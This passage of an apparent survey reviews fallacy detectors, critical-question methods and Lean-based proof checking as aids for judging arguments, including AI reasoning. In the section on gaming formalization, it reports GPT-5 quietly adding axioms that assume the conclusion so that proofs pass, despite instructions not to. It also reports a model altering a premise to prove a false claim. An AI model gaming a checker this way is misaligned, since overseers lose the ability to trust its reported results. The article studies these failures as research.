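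Detectors score lower on LOGIC than on Reddit, although textbook examples should be the easiest because they were written to illustrate one mistake clearly. One reason is that LOGIC has more types, some of which combine several fallacies. The Reddit examples may also be unusually clear, because another user had already spotted the fallacy in each one.

In a fairer comparison, *Beyond Logical Forms* tested o4-mini on textbook examples and real discussions using only the fallacy types they shared. With patterns from the Reddit data, accuracy was 91% on the textbook examples and 84% on Reddit. With patterns from the debates, it was 87% on the textbook examples and 74% on the debates. So the textbook examples were easier, even when the patterns came from the real discussions.

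Political speech is hard for fallacy detectors partly because a sentence may contain only a fragment of an argument. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) gives "We have to practice what we preach" as an example of the slogan type of fallacy. The sentence doesn't include the claim it is meant to support. In the competition the paper describes, systems trained on earlier presidential debates were tested on two from 2024, using text, audio or both.

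The best team scored an F1 of 0.253 at detecting fallacious sentences from the text. The organisers' RoBERTa baseline scored 0.277, or 0.285 with audio added. The 0.34 in the paper's abstract comes from one team's validation data, and that team scored 0.22 on the hidden test. Only 229 of the 2,175 test sentences were fallacious, so a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.19.

That low base rate explains much of the gap between this result and Touché's. If the winning Touché system kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on the debates, its F1 for fallacies would fall from 0.80 to 0.49, because the debates have more than eight sound sentences for every fallacious one. The rest presumably reflects harder text, weaker systems and disputed labels.

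The best macro-F1 for naming the type of fallacy was 0.486. The winning team fine-tuned RoBERTa and used GPT-4 to write extra examples of rare fallacies. The organisers' baseline, an older kind of neural network, scored 0.472. Appeals to emotion made up 142 of the 229 fallacies, and the test contained no slippery slopes, so the score is weak evidence of how well a system identifies some types.

Social media posts can also be difficult because one post may contain several overlapping fallacies. Ramponi and Tonelli (2026), in *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026*, report on a competition that used the Italian tweets in the Faina dataset. Systems had to either list which of 20 fallacy types a post contained or mark each fallacious passage and name its type. A perfect score was impossible because Faina keeps both annotators' labels.

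The main measure was micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all types, so common types count most. A fine-tuned encoder was the best system at listing types, with a micro-F1 of 0.564. A prompted OpenAI model, which received similar labelled posts as examples, scored 0.497. The OpenAI model did better on macro-F1, which gives every type equal weight, scoring 0.368 to the encoder's 0.334. The encoder did well on common types such as loaded language, while the OpenAI model was better at rare ones such as causal oversimplification. Macro-F1 is probably the better guide for someone checking reasoning, since emotive wording seldom makes a proof or a calculation wrong.

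Marking passages was harder. The best micro-F1 was 0.421 when systems had to name the exact fallacy type. When naming the broader family of fallacies earned half credit, a different system reached 0.509, but it scored 0.320 when exact types were required.

### Scores for the newest models

None of these studies gives a detection score for the strongest models of late 2026. Touché's entries included Gemma 4 31B, which scored 0.736 on the base text, almost the same as the much smaller RoBERTa. Singh and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, but they measured how often it flags sound arguments, not how many fallacies it catches, so an F1 score can't be calculated from their results. They also ran it without step-by-step reasoning.

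Stronger models would probably beat 0.807 on Touché's base text. But a score close to 1 would be hard to interpret, because the labels come from the Reddit corpus, and two linguists who read a sample of it barely agreed on which comments were fallacious.

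## Telling a fallacy from a sound argument of the same form

A detector that has learned only to recognize the form of an appeal to authority will flag both the talk-show host's opinion about hot summers and the climatologist's. Testing for this requires scheme-matched valid arguments, which are sound arguments that use the same argumentation scheme as a given fallacy. Fallacy datasets contain hardly any, so researchers have had to write their own.

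In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) wrote fourteen arguments by hand, one sound and one fallacious for each of seven schemes. The sound appeal to expert opinion cites a professor of virology on whether sneezing can spread viruses, while the fallacious one cites Stephen Hawking on whether AI could end the human race. The fallacious argument describes him as an expert on AI, so a reader can catch the fallacy only by knowing that he was a physicist.

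They tested prompted GPT-4 and a RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on Reddit comments and presidential debates. In one test, each system labeled an argument with one of four fallacy types or "none". In another, it labeled the argument only as fallacious or not. The last column shows the number of pairs in which a system flagged the fallacy but not the sound argument.

| System and question | Sound arguments flagged (of 7) | Fallacies flagged (of 7) | Pairs separated (of 7) |
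|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, name the type | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| RoBERTa, fallacy or not | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4, name the type | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or not | 2 | 7 | 5 |

RoBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.80 at telling fallacies from other text in ordinary test data, while GPT-4 scored 0.51. GPT-4 did much better at the same task on the matched pairs.

Fourteen arguments are too few to give reliable rates, and at least one label is debatable. One argument labelled sound rejects a car salesman's case for petrol cars because the salesman drives an electric one. GPT-4 got its pair wrong by flagging this argument as a fallacy, as many people would.

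### What datasets count as sound

Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a much larger test. They first examined the "no fallacy" class in four datasets, which is mostly whatever remains after the builders have collected their fallacies. Two annotators sorted 183 of these items.

| Dataset | Items checked | Scheme-matched arguments | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
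| Reddit corpus | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Only 3 of the 183 items were scheme-matched, so a low false-positive rate on this material is weak evidence of how a detector would treat the climatologist's argument. The 3 is approximate because the annotators had trouble agreeing on which items were scheme-matched. But a deliberate search also found few, with the annotators confirming 10 of 25 hand-picked candidates.

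### Same scheme, different scheme

Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments, two on the same topic as each fallacious comment. Both were meant to be sound and about as long and casual as the comment. One, the matched argument, uses the same scheme as the fallacy but fixes the fault. The other, the wrong-scheme argument, uses a scheme that goes with a different fallacy.

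The Honda complaint from the Touché competition, for instance, generalises from two cars. A matched argument might support the same conclusion with the repair records of thousands of Hondas, while a wrong-scheme argument might rely on a quote from a transmission engineer.

Gemini wrote each argument from scratch, because wording left over from a known fallacy could trigger a detector. A second model, DeepSeek, filtered out the failures, which were mostly matched arguments that had ended up using a different scheme. This left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa.

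A language model wrote the repair-records argument, so a detector might flag it only because it sounds machine-written, or because careful arguments are harder to judge than casual remarks. But the same model wrote the engineer argument, which is equally polished, so either cause should produce flags on both. Neither would lead a detector to call the repair-records argument a hasty generalisation more often than the engineer argument. Singh and colleagues therefore compared how often each set of arguments received the label of the original fallacy.

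The control isn't perfect. The instructions for wrong-scheme arguments allowed a different conclusion and called for a scheme that a reader would recognise. DeepSeek also didn't check whether these arguments answered their own critical questions. These differences could exaggerate the contrast in labels, though they seem unlikely to account for all of it.

The main detector was ModernBERT, a recent encoder, fine-tuned on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own sound comments, 58.9% of the matched arguments and 93.5% of the wrong-scheme ones. It gave 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments the fallacy label for their own scheme, and only 0.4% the original fallacy's label. So it would typically label the engineer argument an appeal to authority, and almost never a hasty generalisation. It gave matched arguments the original fallacy's label about 41 percentage points more often than it did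 wrong-scheme ones.

People who checked 40 of the wrong-scheme arguments judged 77.5% of them sound, so some of the detector's flags were correct. But if those 40 are typical, the detector must have flagged at least 92% of the sound arguments, even if it also flagged every unsound one.

The matched arguments did better, with three volunteers judging 67 of the 72 they checked to be sound. The detector flagged 30 of the 53 arguments from CoCoLoFa that they confirmed as sound, or 57%, so faulty test items explain little of the 58.9% flag rate. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain it either. A ModernBERT model that Singh and colleagues trained and tested on Reddit data flagged 5.7% of the sound comments in the Reddit corpus and 62.0% of the matched arguments.

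Singh and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the detector recognises schemes but can't tell good uses of them from bad ones, since it left about 41% of the matched sound arguments unflagged. A separate study, *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), reports that a similar encoder caught 87% of CoCoLoFa's fallacies. If ModernBERT does about as well, it flags fallacies more often than their sound counterparts, but the difference is much smaller than the benchmark suggests.

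The effect also varies by fallacy. The gap in labels ranged from 11 points for appeals to nature to 73 points for the most affected fallacy. On arguments based on Argotario, the CoCoLoFa detector flagged 79% of sound appeals to authority but 3 of 44 sound generalisations.

### A weaker effect in language models

Singh and colleagues gave the same items to three prompted language models and had them name a fallacy or answer "none" without first reasoning step by step. The last column shows how much more often matched arguments received the original fallacy's label than wrong-scheme arguments did.

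| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own sound comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Gap in original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | 41 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 46 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 26 points |

Sonnet 5 showed a weaker effect than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Singh and colleagues infer that the effect shrinks as models become more capable. Two models from one company are weak evidence for this, particularly since the mid-sized Qwen model had the smallest gap. The strongest current models would probably do better still, especially if they could reason before answering.

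The raw difference in flags depends heavily on what the models are asked. When the prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, all three models flagged the matched arguments less often than CoCoLoFa's own sound comments, by 8 points for Sonnet 5, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku 4.5. GPT-4 had also done better on the 2023 pairs when it didn't have to name the type of fallacy.

Singh and colleagues think that having to name a fallacy discourages models from flagging the dataset's own comments, because most of those comments don't fit any of the names. It may also matter that Gemini wrote the matched arguments to be good, whereas many comments in CoCoLoFa are weak without committing a listed fallacy. Either way, an overseer who only wants to know whether an argument is flawed should probably not also ask the model to name the fallacy.

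There is little evidence from arguments that people wrote. The annotators' searches found 13 scheme-matched arguments, and the CoCoLoFa detector flagged 7 of them, or 54% (confidence interval 29% to 77%). It flagged 19% of the other arguments and 6% of the items that weren't arguments. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but 13 arguments are too few to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary use, and Singh and colleagues say that their 58.9% shouldn't be read as an estimate of it.

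Touché's sound comments may be a better guide, because they come from Reddit and resemble particular fallacies. The CoCoLoFa detector's false-positive rate is 26% on them, compared with 16% on ordinary Reddit comments and 43% on machine-written matched arguments based on Reddit.

### Training on near-identical pairs

One remedy, called counterfactual data augmentation, is to train detectors on pairs of arguments that differ only in whether the reasoning is sound. Singh had GPT-4 write 703 such pairs. In one, "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry" becomes an argument that he must be a terrible guitar player. A detector that flags the word "so" would get one of the two wrong.

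Singh fine-tuned DeBERTa, another encoder, on CoCoLoFa with and without the pairs, then tested it on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit. Half were sound, and about 60% of the sound ones contained phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say". Singh also tested two Llama models, with either a one-line yes-or-no question or more detailed instructions.

| Detector | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught |
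|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| DeBERTa, CoCoLoFa and pairs | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-line question | 54.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed instructions | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one-line question | 74.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, detailed instructions | 18.7% | 98.7% |

The pairs cut DeBERTa's false alarms by more than half and raised the share of fallacies it caught. Its F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 0.862 to 0.866, so the improvement was barely visible on that benchmark.

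Singh presents the trained encoder as the safer choice because it doesn't depend on prompt wording. This is a fair point, since both Llama models did badly with the one-line question. But an overseer can write a prompt once and reuse it, and with detailed instructions an 8-billion-parameter model raised about a third as many false alarms as the encoder. The Llama results also show that a yes-or-no question doesn't keep false alarms low by itself.

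The evidence for the gain from the pairs is a single training run of one kind of encoder. Many of the remaining false alarms were on scheme-matched arguments: reasonable worries about who funded a study, slippery slopes with evidence for each step, and either/or arguments with only two possible options. The hunger pair may not help much with these, because a detector can learn to reject absurd conclusions without learning to check whether an expert is qualified. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether training on a better set of sound examples would reduce false alarms on their matched arguments.

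### Asking the critical questions

Another remedy is to follow Walton's procedure of identifying the scheme and then asking its critical questions. Detectors already seem fairly good at recognising schemes, so the missing step is asking the questions. In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025) built software that works in these two stages.

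One of their examples is the argument that gun owners should need a background check and training because drivers need a licence. The software should recognise this as an argument from analogy and look up the three critical questions for that form. One is whether differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. If the software finds that they do, it marks the argument as suspect and shows the user that question as the reason, so the user knows what to check even if they disagree.

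For training and testing, GPT models wrote 3,566 textbook-style arguments covering 20 schemes, and experts answered the critical questions for about half of them. The best scheme classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on these arguments but only 0.01 on arguments from real broadcast debates, where speakers leave premises unstated. Merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training on 187 real examples raised the debate F1 to 0.45.

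In the second stage, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.74 at answering the questions when given evidence that the annotators had supplied, and 0.71 without it. GPT-4 scored about 0.63 either way. It answered yes too often, including on 53% of the questions to which the experts had answered no. The experts' agreement with one another on the answers had a kappa of only 0.42.

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two stages separately, so it's unclear how often the whole process reaches the right verdict. If each answer has a 74% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three answers about an analogy would be right only about 40% of the time, even with the correct scheme. The software did worst on subjective questions and on those that need good outside evidence, such as whether two cases are alike. A stronger model with web search would presumably answer many of them better, but most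 of the work would then be fact-checking.

Other researchers have models question their own reasoning. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) have a model draft a plan, answer eight fixed questions about it, and start again unless at least seven answers are positive. After five failed attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten the model uses its plan regardless. They report better answers from five models of the time on the small reasoning and mathematics portions of a general benchmark.

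One of the eight questions is whether the logical connections are valid, and a plan can fail it and still pass overall. The questions are also very general. One is "Does the reasoning process avoid fallacies or logical errors?", and a model that could answer it reliably wouldn't need the other seven. That question would also be invalid by the standard of *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), which had journalists and fact-checkers label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and counted a question as invalid if it could apply to any text.

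In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) used more specific questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme each model had used and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. Each model then defended its argument, and Claude and GPT-5.4 scored the defence. The two scorers agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, but chance alone would produce around 70% agreement because only 18.2% of the scored defences failed.

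The questions exposed some clear faults, including 144 cases of self-contradiction. But most low scores went to models that qualified their claims under questioning, and low-scoring defences contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 55% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 1%. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate a fair concession from an evasive one. A judge who relied on these scores might prefer a model that confidently defends a mistake to one that admits doubt.

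*TRACE* (2026) proposes keeping a record of which critical questions an AI agent answered, which it dodged and which defeated its argument. The record would show a judge where to look, but someone would still have to check the answers.

### What a flag is worth to a judge

Suppose that 5% of the arguments in a model's output are flawed and that a detector catches 80% of those. The 80% is close to what the winning Touché system achieved, but the 5% is only for illustration. Out of 1,000 arguments, 50 would be flawed and the detector would catch 40. The number of false alarms among the other 950 depends on the false-positive rate.

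| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | Llama 3.1 8B, detailed instructions | 88 | 31% |
| 16.6% | ModernBERT, CoCoLoFa's own sound comments | 158 | 20% |
| 26.7% | DeBERTa, trained with pairs | 254 | 14% |
| 37.6% | Claude Sonnet 5, matched arguments | 357 | 10% |
| 58.9% | ModernBERT, matched arguments | 560 | 7% |

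At a false positive rate of 16.6%, the judge reads 198 flagged arguments and finds 40 of the 50 flawed ones. Reading 198 arguments at random would turn up about 10, so the detector saves a lot of work even though four in five flags are wrong. At a rate of 58.9%, the judge has to read 600 flagged arguments to find the same 40, and a random 600 would include 30. A flag then raises the chance that an argument is flawed only from 5% to about 7%, which is little reason to reject the argument.

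The bottom row applies only if every sound argument uses the same scheme as some fallacy. If only a fifth of sound arguments did and the rest were like CoCoLoFa's ordinary comments, the false-positive rate would be about 25%, and 14% of flags would be right. Nobody has measured this mix in model-written reasoning. For half the flags to be right under the same assumptions, the false-positive rate would need to be about 4%, less than half the lowest rate in the table.

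## Translating arguments into formal logic for machine checking

Another way to judge an argument is to translate it into formal logic and use software to check whether the conclusion follows. A language model turns the sentences into formulas, adds the premises the writer left unstated, and passes the result to a solver or a proof checker. A solver searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A proof checker tests whether every step of a finished proof obeys the rules of logic. Both are very reliable, but neither can check whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences or whether the premises are true.

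### Searching for a counterexample

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* describes NL2FOL, a system that uses first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and "if". In one example, somebody meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. NL2FOL handles this in five steps:

1. Separate the claim (a tall man loves cheese) from what is supposed to follow (all tall people like cheese).
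2. Pick out the people and things mentioned, and their properties: being tall, loving cheese, liking cheese.
3. Ask a model whether any of these properties implies another. Here the system adds that anyone who loves cheese likes it, and the reverse.
4. Combine everything into one formula. Without the added premises, it is ∃x (Tall(x) ∧ Loves(x)) ⇒ ∀y (Tall(y) ⇒ Likes(y)), or "if some tall person loves cheese, then every tall person likes it".
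5. Ask a solver whether the formula can be false. If it can, call the argument a fallacy.

The solver finds a case with two tall people, John and Jane, in which only John likes cheese. A language model then explains the case in English, so a judge who knows no logic can follow the explanation and disagree with it. That is harder when the judge sees only a label such as "faulty generalisation".

Half of the test items were fallacies, so flagging everything would score an F1 of 0.67. These are the results with GPT-4o:

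| Method | F1, LOGIC | F1, LOGIC-Climate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o with NL2FOL | 0.78 | 0.80 |

LOGIC's examples came from public websites, so GPT-4o may have seen them during training. On climate news, it caught 42% of the fallacies when asked directly and 80% with NL2FOL. But every newspaper passage in the test is a fallacy, so a system that flags whatever it can't deduce will do well. The sound sentences came from SNLI and describe simple scenes, such as two dogs that are fighting in a field and are therefore outside, so the test doesn't measure how many decent newspaper arguments such a system would also flag.

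Even the example about dogs depends on an unstated premise, that a field is outdoors. Without that premise, the solver finds a counterexample and reports a fallacy. Without the step that adds background knowledge, NL2FOL flagged about 81% of the sound sentences in the LOGIC test as fallacies, compared with 26% for the best version with that step. Experts who reviewed 100 of its mistakes traced 54 to background knowledge and only 13 to writing the final formula.

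Letting the model add premises also gives it a lot of control over the verdict. In another example, a boy jumps on a skateboard, and the argument concludes that he is doing a trick. It passes because the model adds the doubtful premise that jumping on a skateboard is doing a trick. The appeal to the climatologist would also pass if the model added that whatever climatologists say about the climate is true, and a similar premise about talk-show hosts would make the host's argument pass. The solver can't help decide which premises are reasonable, so somebody still has to make that judgment.

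### What a pass in Lean certifies

In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a proof checker to a model's explanation of a fallacy instead of to the argument itself. They tested 15 model configurations, including some models both with and without extended thinking. Each configuration gave up to three fallacy labels to each of 107 statements from LOGIC-Climate and explained every label. The system then translated the explanations into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

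About 37% of the translations compiled at the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then repaired the rest using Lean's error messages, and the average share that compiled rose to 91% after one round and 99% after four. The table shows four of the configurations. Its percentages are shares of the labels each configuration gave, and an answer of "no fallacy" counts as a failure.

| Model | Labels given | Passed in Lean | Passed and matched a human label | Number matched |
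|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 227 | 94% | 23% | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 290 | 98% | 18% | 52 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 | 193 | 90% | 20% | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 302 | 92% | 18% | 54 |

Across all 15, between 90% and 98% of labels passed, but only 18% to 23% both passed and matched. The sample proof that Huang and colleagues publish explains how so many can pass. It concerns the statement that very strange things are happening on Earth, which a model might call a faulty generalisation. In plain English, the Lean code contains:

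- **Assumed:** if some evidence is vague, and a claim is unspecific and draws a broad conclusion, then the claim is a faulty generalisation.
- **Assumed:** the evidence is vague.
- **Assumed:** the claim is unspecific.
- **Assumed:** the claim draws a broad conclusion.
- **Proved:** the claim is a faulty generalisation.

Lean checks only that the last line follows from the other four, which it obviously does. The code doesn't define "vague" or "faulty generalisation", so to Lean they are just names. If we replaced "faulty generalisation" with "sound argument" throughout, Lean would still accept the proof. The rule also doesn't require the vague evidence to be evidence for the claim in question, so anything vague would satisfy it.

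Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that the conclusion can be derived from the encoded premises. They also tentatively suggest that many labels that passed without matching are plausible alternative readings. Some may be, but passing is almost no evidence of that, because a wrong label can pass in the same way.

The match rate is low partly because the models gave more labels than the humans did. The models averaged between 1.8 and 2.8 labels per statement, while 72% of the statements have only one human label. If a model gives three labels to a statement with one human label, at least two are mismatches. The 107 statements have at most 167 human labels in total, so no more than 55% of Gemini's 302 labels could have matched. Gemini had the lowest match rate of the 15 but matched more human labels than DeepSeek, which gave far fewer labels.

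The human labels are questionable too, as they are in other fallacy datasets. For example, the dataset labels one statement an intentional fallacy, though it contains only the claim that a man named Barrie now works for a climate institute in Canberra. Fourteen of the 15 configurations detected no fallacy, which seems right, but ForEx scored those answers as failures.

### When the translation changes the argument

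The sample proof in ForEx assumes its rule openly. A model can also add an assumption because it has failed to find a proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in plain English. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), then prove or disprove the conclusion.

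When a model wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, even after they hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported that they couldn't find a proof. In a second set-up, the model finalized its translation before writing the proof separately. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to change the translation. Of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, 59 assumed the conclusion, which Lean accepts because any statement follows from itself.

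Software can catch added axioms by comparing the two versions, but mistranslations are harder to detect. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, then proved a conclusion that was false under the original wording. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used to look for unfaithful translations, missed the change.

A translation can also hide an error by correcting it. Suppose a solution says that 2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16, so x = 7. The middle step should be 2x = 14. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) planted changes like this in mathematical proofs and asked seven models, most of them small, to translate the altered proofs. The models often restored the original step. Lean could then accept the proof, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the written solution was sound.

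A failed check does not show that a step is wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating reasoning steps into Lean, reports that whether a check succeeds depends partly on quirks of how Lean searches for proofs.

### Proofs in mathematics and software

Machine checking works much better when the terms have exact definitions. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which holds over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A proof can use any of these theorems if it shows that the theorem's conditions hold. Anyone who tried to prove the earlier claim about a continuous function on an open interval couldn't do this, so the checker doesn't need to recognise the mistake as a familiar type.

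Translating proofs used to take years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. A computer can check a proof that is too long for any judge to read and assess.

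The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, is an even larger case. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

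- The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported compiling it and getting the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

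The last check guards against bugs in Lean itself, which has had at least one bug that could have let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Only the first check required people to judge what something meant, and they had done most of that work before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a description of the formal statement 16 months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so Alpöge could not choose a version that was easier to prove.

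### What people still have to check

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. For example, under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

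Nobody could prove that version, so the slip would be noticed. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks. One was that an analytic function has a logarithm if and only if it meets two conditions. In the translation by an agent built on GPT-5.2, the second condition was always true, so it ruled nothing out. Overall, 87% of this agent's translations compiled, but automatic judges accepted only 58% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap came from real errors.

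Newer models make far fewer detectable errors. With a single prompt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled about 95% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these, but two newer models reviewed those 54 more closely and found real translation errors in only four. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so they may contain errors too.

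The statement itself can be long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The essential definitions take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. A judge also has to check that the formal theorem is the one claimed in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

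Software verification has the same limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, so a library could satisfy all of them and still return the wrong answer.

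## Which technical errors have the form of a fallacy

Most of the reasoning a judge has to check is ordinary prose with no formal proof. Some technical errors in it have a recognisable form, which a fallacy detector could help find, but many look exactly like correct steps.

### The same form, right and wrong

Suppose a trace about infinite sums contains these two steps:

- The terms of 1/n² tend to zero fast enough for the p-series test, so the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges.
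- The terms of 1/n tend to zero, so the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … converges.

A sum converges if its running total approaches a finite number. The p-series test covers sums of 1/nᵖ, which converge exactly when p is greater than 1. The step about 1/n² applies the test correctly, with p = 2. The step about 1/n relies on the false rule that a sum converges whenever its terms tend to zero. The terms 1/3 + 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on, so the total grows without limit. A numerical check could mislead because the total grows so slowly that the first million terms add up to only about 14.4.

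Both steps draw a conclusion about the sum from a fact about the terms. Apart from the name of the test, only the words "fast enough" hint at which step is wrong, and a model could just as easily write them in the wrong step.

We could describe the mistake as a fallacy. If a sum converges, its terms tend to zero. Inferring that a sum converges because its terms tend to zero is the same mistake as concluding that it rained because the street is wet. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, lists treating a necessary condition as sufficient among its examples of fatal errors. But the rule being used doesn't appear in the trace, so the fault could equally be a false unstated premise, as in the earlier example of a continuous function. Either way, a checker needs some calculus to notice the problem.

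An arithmetic slip has even less form to recognise. If a trace contains 17 × 24 = 418, the figure is about the right size and ends in the right digit, so a checker has to do the multiplication to find that the answer is 408.

### Sound steps that look like fallacies

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what it calls proof by example with the claim that 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every positive whole number n. The values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 80 and 728, all multiples of 8, and the faulty proof is to conclude from these cases that the claim always holds. The claim is true, but three cases don't prove it.

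Checking four remainders, by contrast, does prove that 9ⁿ is always one more than a multiple of 8. 9ⁿ is the square of the odd number 3ⁿ, and an odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 when divided by 8. The squares of those remainders are 1, 9, 25 and 49, each of which is one more than a multiple of 8. The same is therefore true of every odd square, including 9ⁿ. Someone who noticed only that a general conclusion followed a few worked cases would call both this argument and the one from three examples hasty generalisations. But the four remainders cover every odd number, while the three examples leave out n = 4.

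A proof by induction can look circular because it assumes the claim for one number to prove it for the next. Suppose 9ⁿ − 1 is a multiple of 8 for some n. Then 9ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 equals 9 × (9ⁿ − 1) + 8, which is also a multiple of 8. This isn't circular, because the case n = 1 gives n = 2, which gives n = 3, and so on.

Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate begging the question with a proof that √2 is irrational, which begins by assuming that √2 is irrational. The standard proof begins with an almost identically worded assumption, that √2 is rational, and derives a contradiction.

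In tests on everyday arguments, fallacy detectors flagged many sound comments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. Their false-positive rates may be different on proofs.

### What kinds of errors models make

Mahdavi and colleagues studied the errors models make when writing olympiad proofs. Seven evaluators marked solutions by five models to a total of 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was studying for, a relevant doctorate. They judged at least 89% of each model's solutions incorrect, and labelled the flawed ones with one or more of six "fallacies".

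| Type | Illustration in the paper | Nearest textbook fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by example | Solves a puzzle for one, two and three walls, then states the pattern for any number | Hasty generalisation |
| Begging the question | Assumes that √2 is irrational | Begging the question |
| Solution by trial and error | Finds some functions that fit an equation and ignores the rest | Hasty generalisation, roughly |
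| Proposal without verification | Describes a strategy for a game and declares that it wins | None; the claim just has no support |
| Inventing wrong facts | Cites a "Harmonic Square Root Theorem", which doesn't exist | None |
| Calculation mistakes | Squares both sides of an inequality where it should cube them | None |

Inventing wrong facts was the most common type of error for four of the five models and the second most common for the fifth. Proposals without verification were the second most common overall. The paper gives the exact frequencies only in charts. Proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems that ask for a final answer, where a model can guess the answer from small cases.

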